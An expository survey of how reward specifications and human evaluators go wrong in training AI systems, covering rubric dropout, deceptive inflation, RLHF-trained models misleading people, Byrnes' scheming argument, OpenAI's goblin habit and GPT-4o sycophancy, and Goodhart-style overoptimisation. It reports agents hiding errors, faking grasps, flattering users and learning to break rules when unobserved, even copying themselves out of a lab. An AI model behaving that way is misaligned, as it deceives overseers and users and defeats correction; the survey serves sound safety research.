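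Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were similar, and stopping training without dropout at the best moment would have given scores of 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the later averages with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. The measure Mahmoud and colleagues propose for deciding when to stop might be more useful, but nobody has compared the two.

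Dropout, which removes criteria at random, works less well when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the agent still gets credit for the same trick. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together. But dropout mainly addresses a lenient judge. The stronger judge in these tests also marked answers against a rubric, and dropout cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks.

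Rubrics written before training miss faults that emerge only as the agent changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a method by Rezaei and others that adds the missing criteria during training, deriving them by comparing pairs of answers. The method turns the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw in human graders into a procedure. Mahmoud and colleagues did not try it on their own agents, but list it among the natural next steps.

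Developers can also add a criterion by hand once they notice a fault. *CogEvol* (2026), a company's report on models that build interactive teaching materials, describes training that produced educational games that looked convincing but that nobody could play. The developers changed the reward so that a program operated each page and checked whether it responded. On that check, the earlier model scored 18.8 for games and the released model 57.6. Human testers found that the share of unusable pages fell from 25 to 10 per cent. The repair worked because a program can test whether a game responds, but no program can test a story for dullness in the same way.

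In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduce criteria one at a time. When they trained agents on a single criterion for stories, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. With four criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/6. The judge, a frozen copy of the untrained agent, compares pairs of stories on each criterion instead of scoring each story separately.

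Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained agent's story to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is the best human evidence for any of these remedies, but only judge models compared the method with training on a fixed rubric. On one story benchmark, the method beat the untrained model 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for fixed-rubric training and 65.7 per cent for rubric dropout. On a second benchmark, rubric dropout did worse than fixed-rubric training (55.4 against 61.1 per cent).

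The curriculum may not account for most of the improvement in the stories. Pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached 69.6 per cent on the first benchmark, while the curriculum with separate scores reached only 55.7, below ordinary training. The pattern reversed on HealthBench, where the curriculum with separate scores achieved nearly the whole gain. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge model can reliably score a checkable criterion, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, but must compare two stories to judge whether a plot is clear. Christiano and colleagues had asked human evaluators for comparisons instead of scores for a similar reason.

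## What evaluators reward without meaning to

Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether or not the evaluator meant to reward it. Evaluators reward the wrong thing in two main ways. They may see only part of what the agent did and reward it because that part looked good. They may also reward a feature that often accompanies the quality they value, as length accompanies thoroughness, even when the quality is missing.

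### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano and colleagues also used comparisons of clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI reported that the hand learned to hover in front of the object, where it appeared on camera to have grasped it.

A single camera gives little sense of depth, so a hand closing on the air in front of an object can look the same as a hand grasping it. Evaluators who see only the film then have no reason to prefer the real grasp. The fake is presumably easier to learn, so the agent is likely to learn it first, even if it has no idea that anyone is watching.

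The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth, but somebody first had to notice that the hand was empty. Lines would not have helped with the robot arm that pressed too hard on a patient, because no camera angle would have revealed the excess force.

### Hiding faults and advertising merits

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which evaluators see only part of what happens. In its model, an evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. A reward model trained on these choices learns how good a trajectory looks, which may differ from how good it is.

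One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose that a working installation is worth 5, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because nobody finds out about it. Half of all attempts succeed. An open attempt is then worth

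0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5

on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.

If the log contains nothing about the program, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure will value that log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2. This is well above the 0.5 for an open attempt, so the agent learns to hide errors. It would stop only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 80 per cent likely.

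Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They count this as deception because they define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system intends to.

A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Some software prints nothing when it installs correctly, so an empty log may mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. The agent can turn on a long log that proves its success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. If the evaluator distrusts empty logs enough, the agent learns to produce the long one anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A writing agent would make the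 same mistake if it explained its own symbolism in case a hurried evaluator missed it.

They also proved that, in their model, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these two distortions when compared with the truly best policy. The central step is simple arithmetic. Let J be a policy's true average return, E⁺ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. The apparent return is

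J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher too, so its overestimate is larger, its underestimate is smaller, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who would judge correctly if they could see everything. Real evaluators can go wrong in other ways.

A designer who knew what evaluators believe when they see an empty log could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and the ordinary method in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices in that version did not fully determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error,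 so even unlimited comparisons can't show how much the evaluator minds the hiding. With real people, the designer would also have to find out what each evaluator assumes about things they can't see.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Evaluators may have all the information in front of them but not enough time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained on a reward that imitated human approval. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to choose the correct one of two answers to a question about a long text, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

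After training, people approved of the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often across three set-ups, though it was hardly more often correct. People's error rates in judging it rose from 31–43 per cent to 46–59 per cent. When the model was wrong, they were 18 to 24 points more likely than before to think it was right.

The trained model invented convincing statistics and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote. People used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not put in less effort.

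Later work casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. So the agent could seldom learn to be right, and the reward model could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

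Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three set-ups with complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures are still good evidence of what can happen when the reward cannot depend on the truth, but weak evidence of how much training makes a typical chatbot mislead people.

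### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

More time and better cameras would reduce these errors, but Steven Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that they would not solve the underlying problem. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly every reward that researchers use fits this definition.

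No evaluator catches every violation of a rule, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Because some violations are rewarded, training reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules". Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to break rules when it can get away with it, and to extend this to much worse behaviour, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory to gain power.

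Byrnes argues that setting traps for the agent would not change what it wants, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. Replacing the evaluator with a learned reward model would not help either, since an agent that can fool a person can also fool a model of that person.

Whether an agent learns to follow a rule depends a lot on whether it can tell when the evaluator will miss a violation. Suppose that the evaluator catches 90 per cent of violations, and that a violation earns −1 if caught and 1 if missed. An agent that can't tell which violations will be missed gets an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per violation, and learns to obey. An agent that can tell gets 1 each time by breaking the rule only in those cases. The robot hand could learn which violations would be missed because the camera never moved.

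One commenter on the post similarly objects that overseers do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. The commenter adds that training rewards actions over a limited period, so a plan to seize power that takes longer to succeed should earn no reward. Byrnes answers that the claim is about what the agent would want if it were sure of not being caught, whether or not it ever gets the chance. He adds that people also make plans that extend far beyond the rewards they have experienced, such as a ten-year-old with a thirty-year career plan.

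The objection shows that the outcome Byrnes describes isn't inevitable, though Byrnes is right that a low rate of detected violations is weak evidence of what an agent would do unobserved. Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns as brains do. The argument applies less directly to today's language models, which, Byrnes says in a footnote, do not get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah propose a partial remedy for bad behaviour that evaluators cannot notice. They optimise the agent only over short periods and rely on an overseer's approval to account for the long term, so that the agent's long-term plans follow strategies people can predict. Byrnes rejects this mainly because it would limit what the agent can do.

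### Goblins

Evaluators can also reward something that is easy to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one of the company's rewards gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not look especially alarming. Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and another investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. Its instructions were to act as a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language".

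Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as the average response without it. The instructions may explain part of this, since a playful writer might well reach for a goblin. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

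OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. The reward that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers with the creature words. Nobody had asked for these words, but they evidently accompanied the kind of playfulness that the reward favoured. OpenAI does not say how much the words added to a score.

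### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. The words could still be much rarer without the instructions. For example, tripling could mean a rise from 1 to 3 mentions per 100 answers with the instructions, but from 1 to 3 per 5,000 without them.

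OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned a high reward mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often as training went on. The company then reused some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. This made the model even more likely to mention goblins, including in answers that could become later examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

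In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even without a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that discouraged the model from mentioning them.

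The timing, the audit and the habit's concentration in one setting are good evidence that the reward caused it. But OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reward, which would have shown how much of the habit was due to the reward.

OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The problem is repetition across many answers, which an evaluator who scores one answer at a time cannot see. The evaluator's limited view therefore played a part here too.

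Learned reward models can also favour particular words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One gave its highest score to "LOVE" and ranked the obscure word "sonder" near the top. Another, from the same developer, favoured "freedom". The models also overvalued common words, and some gave very low scores to words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in the rejected answers that models learn from. One-word answers are an unusual test, but the large differences between models suggest that many of these preferences did not come from values that people generally share.

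### Length, formatting and confidence

In open collections of human preferences, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63 per cent of the time, according to earlier research that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites. In reward models trained on such data, this mild tendency became a strong correlation between length and reward. Longer answers often contain more, so people may have chosen them for their content rather than their length.

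*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer one. The models agreed with people in only 20.3 to 50.7 per cent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50. The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which style favoured the answer people had rejected, so the figures do not measure the models' general accuracy, but they suggest that length and formatting often outweighed whatever had made people prefer the other answer. On RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark that tests for the same weakness, the five models averaged 52.5 per cent.

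A confident tone has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because an evaluator who cannot check a claim in three minutes can still see at once that the answer is long, neatly formatted and confidently worded.

### Agreement that people deserve

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to flatter users and agree with them. A common explanation is that human evaluators like agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. But a model should agree with users who are right.

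Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items. They then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the first dataset below, this was 35.5 − 24.9 = 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, the two responses agreed with the user equally.

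| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People in all three datasets preferred agreement with valid factual claims, as they should. The datasets differed most in whether people preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters are members of the public who write their own prompts, so they may be judging responses to their own claims. In HH-RLHF, paid workers only imagined they had written the request. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries in a project on differing values. Having a personal stake in the answer may explain some of the difference, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

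Even if evaluators reward agreement only when the user's claim is valid, a reward model trained on mostly valid claims may learn to reward agreement with any claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking the validity of the claims in preference data and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting.

Written criteria can also encourage undue agreement. The same researchers picked 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge model favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised these values and compared it with versions whose rubrics suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the values emphasised than with them suppressed. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked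 at random shifted agreement in both directions.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

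The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Changes to how the model used memory and fresh data may also have contributed.

The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

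The testers had noticed something they could not fully describe and that the measurements had not shown, much as Polanyi would have expected. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the figures look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

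OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who presses the approval button has seen one answer, but not what happens after following its advice. Chandna and colleagues distinguish such users from paid annotators, and think that optimising for users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. Their doubts about Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore don't apply to the approval button.

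### When the feature is a mistake

People sometimes want long answers, confident advice or a goblin, so rewarding these things is not always an error. Rewards for agreement are the easiest to judge, because whether an answer should agree with the user often depends on whether the user is right, while no comparable fact determines how long a story should be.

A designer can start by changing only the feature, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the extract from *Rabbit, Run*. If people stop preferring the longer answer when both versions contain the same information, they had been choosing it for the information. If they still prefer it, they may enjoy the fuller style or may be mistaking length for content, and the designer can't tell which from this comparison alone.

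A reward can reasonably be called a mistake if evaluators would no longer want to give it once they knew what had earned it. They would presumably withdraw a reward that an answer earned by repeating itself, but not one that a story earned by its rhythm. By this test, rewarding a confident tone is a mistake when the facts are doubtful, but confidence may be part of what people value in a speech.

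The criterion can fail because people's considered opinions can be wrong too, as the jam study suggested. It also doesn't specify whose opinion counts. Users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, and OpenAI overruled them. That seems right when a model encourages someone's rash decision, but a company that dismissed every preference it found shallow would replace its users' taste with its own.

### Taking a feature out of the reward

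Developers can try to remove an unwanted feature from the preference data or from the trained reward model. Companies usually collect more pairs and discard those that show the bias. One project kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method that keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts, then retrains the reward model.

Liu and colleagues edit the finished reward model instead. Its last step multiplies a list of numbers h, which represents the answer, by a list of weights w and adds the results. They find the direction C in which h tends to change as an attribute such as length changes, and subtract part of the weight that lies in that direction:

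w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C,

where w·C means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, and λ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose that h has only two entries, one for content and one for length, and that w = (2, 1). If longer answers had no more content than short ones, C would be (0, 1). A full edit, with λ = 1, would leave (2, 0), which keeps the content and ignores the length. But longer answers usually do have more content, so C might be (0.6, 0.8). Then w·C = 2, C·C = 1, and the full edit gives

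w′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The edited model gives content less than half its previous weight and penalises length. Applying half the edit gives weights of 1.4 for content and 0.2 for length, which removes most of the reward for length and keeps most of the reward for content.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues limit how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preferences, and choose the edit strength that changes the scores most within that limit. For each new dataset, the method then selects the attributes that seem to influence the scores most. On the pairs where people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer, the edits raised the five models' average agreement with people from about 33 to 51 per cent, which is a large gain but only about as good as guessing.

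They also used one edited reward model to train two small language models. An independent judge model rated the results as less padded and less flattering, with about the same quality. No people judged the results, and the judge model may have its own biases, as some do with long stories.

Another control limits the sign of each weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward as a weighted sum of rubric items, using preferences from a language model that followed the written principles for the chatbot Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. Requiring undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or less made the reward depend less on users' stated opinions. This constraint suits sycophancy, which is undesirable by definition, better than length, which improves some answers and makes others worse.

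The edits and the sign limits both work only if someone names the feature beforehand. Liu and colleagues' method can select automatically among length, confidence and flattery, but only because the researchers had listed them. They would probably not have listed goblins before OpenAI's users began to complain.

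## How optimisation enlarges a specification error

Training can turn a mild bias in evaluators' judgements, such as a preference for longer answers, into a serious fault. Developers usually check a specification on ordinary behaviour, where it may match evaluators' judgements almost perfectly. Training then searches for behaviour with an unusually high score. Some of that behaviour scores highly because it is good and some because the specification overrates it, so training reinforces the overrated behaviour along with the good.

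The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true value falls.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose that a performer divides 10 units of effort between grace, g, and flourish, f. The specification and the evaluators' true standard are

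score = 2√g + 0.5f

value = score − 0.1f².

Because of the square root, each extra unit of grace adds less than the one before. Evaluators enjoy a little flourish, but a lot of it irritates them, and the score does not include that irritation.

| Flourish | Grace | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 9 | 6.50 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.66 | 6.26 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.90 | 5.30 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.00 | 3.40 |

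The score and the value both rise until about f = 0.85, where the value peaks and starts to fall. The score keeps rising to its maximum at f = 6. By then the performer has gained 0.68 points of score and lost 2.92 points of value.

If untrained performers all put between 0 and 0.8 units into flourish, the score and the value rank any two of them in the same order. A developer who tested the score on pairs of these performers would find no mistakes. The error is at most 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 in that range, but at f = 6 it is 3.6, about 56 times as large. Training has moved the performer to a level of flourish where the same formula is badly wrong.

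Purely random error would do less harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the value does, and a performance scores 2 points above average, its true value is expected to be 1 point above average. The other point is noise, but a higher score still means a better performance on average. For the true value to fall, the error usually has to grow in the direction that training pushes the agent.

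### What happens to qualities the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. A person wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's score includes only some of the attributes.

They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that is scored. For example, a diver who cared only about marks would accept more strain on the back as long as it made the entry slightly cleaner.

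The lowest level may be tolerable, so this result alone does not show that the person ends up worse off. A further theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation can push the person's utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if, for instance, attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and its benefit relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero. The agent then keeps making a trade that was worthwhile at the start but no longer is.

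The error does less harm in the performer's case because the score still rewards grace. If the score were only 0.5f, the performer would put all 10 units into flourish, for a score of 5 and a value of 5 − 10 = −5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the score includes, the designer eventually ends up worse off than before.

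The assumption that everything competes for the same resources fits a performer's effort or a text with a word limit. It is less convincing for qualities that support each other. A writer who makes an argument clearer may also improve its rhythm, so rewarding only clarity could improve rhythm too.

### When a score cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a score as hackable, relative to a true value, if changing from one policy to another can raise the score and lower the true value. The performer's score is hackable because moving from f = 2 to f = 6 raises the score and lowers the true value.

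A simplified score can sometimes avoid this. Suppose that a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because raising it never lowers the total value. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic, worth 1, scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, together worth 2.

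Most of these safe cases disappear once policies can act at random. Suppose that a poor, a fair and an excellent performance have values of 0, 6 and 10 and scores of 0, 4 and 10. The score ranks all three correctly. But a policy that gives an excellent performance half the time and a poor one otherwise averages 5 on both scales. Switching to it from the fair performance raises the score from 4 to 5 but lowers the value from 6 to 5.

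Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a score can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true value does, or if either the score or the true value is the same for every policy. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable score that differs from the true value. This second result is of little help with neural networks, because they assign probabilities to actions and adjust them continuously.

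Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a score hackable, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the pair. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical standard. The score must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and a trained policy counts as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the starting policy's. A performer who started at f = 0 would count as reward hacking beyond about f = 1.7. The standard does not measure the value already lost between 0.85 and 1.7.

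### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

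ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

over the answers y that the optimised policy π writes, where ρ is the original policy. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If π always gives an answer that ρ gave once in a hundred times, it is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty on straying from the original model is a multiple of the same quantity. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL, as their measure of distance.

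They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the original model writes n answers and a program picks the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was reinforcement learning. With the original policy's gold score set to 0, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

where α describes the initial gain and β the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score is then 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and is back to 0 at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, more candidates make the chosen answer worse.

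The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same distance does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

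These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and their exact numbers are out of date, but the same rise and fall has appeared in newer settings, including training on rubrics. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked near step 240, while the score from the training judge kept climbing to 72 per cent.

Later work also examined which errors cause the fall. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the order of only the best answers with proxies that reversed only the worst. Errors among the best answers seemed tolerable while the agent stayed near its original policy, but they made the win rate collapse as it moved further away. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough for useful training. This is a problem for matters of taste, because evaluators often disagree most about the best outputs. *When Errors Can Be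 Beneficial* (2026) identifies another way errors can do harm, which is that the agent can linger near a bad answer with a middling score and learn more slowly, even if that answer never becomes its final choice.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. In their theory, the possible gain grows roughly as

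√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL. A developer should therefore let the policy move further only as ln M grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data adds about 40 per cent. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy ln M without the square root did almost as well. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form.

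No people judged the answers in either study. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't include any gap between the labels and what people really want, like the one in the robot hand example. With human labels, that gap adds to the one they measured.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual defence is a penalty on distance from the original policy, but it is hard to set because the right penalty cannot be determined from the score. In the performer's case, a penalty of 0.1f² would happen to cancel the error exactly. With a weaker penalty of 0.02f², the performer settles near f = 3, where the value is only about 5.9. With a stronger penalty of 0.5f², the performer stops near f = 0.18 and misses more than half of the available improvement.

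*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for restraint. It proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that fully optimises a fixed score for outcomes will do worse than an uninformed policy, unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. However little information people can give, some score combined with the right amount of restraint does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof that full optimisation does worse assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about others, or at most gives information about a cluster of similar ones. Human taste is more regular than this assumes, so the result may overstate how much evaluators would have to specify.

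The penalty does not correct the score, and it works best against errors that grow gradually as the agent moves away from familiar behaviour. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" and notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models succeeds without it. One of the paper's two examples used rule-based rewards, so it is weak evidence about training with a reward for style.

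Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail even when the policy barely changes. This can happen when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one in a billion of the original policy's answers is overrated by at least 1,000 points. Raising the frequency of such answers to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL of about 0.15. If errors of a million points occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, raising their frequency to once in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, but the KL is only 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so the average true quality need not improve.

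If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the value without limit. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value were not independent. The performer's error isn't independent either, because it comes from the same flourishes that annoy the evaluators, and it can do damage without extreme values.

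Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tried a different measure of distance. They made a reward heavy-tailed artificially by raising its size to a power of up to 10, which exaggerates extreme scores but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A test on pairs would therefore not detect the change. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, it usually rose and levelled off. One version of this measure is

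ln(sum over answers of π² / ρ),

which grows very quickly if the agent makes a rare answer much more common. For the million-point errors above it is about 18, compared with a KL of 0.0003. This protects against rare, hugely overrated answers. It does little about a modest bonus for length that applies to every answer.

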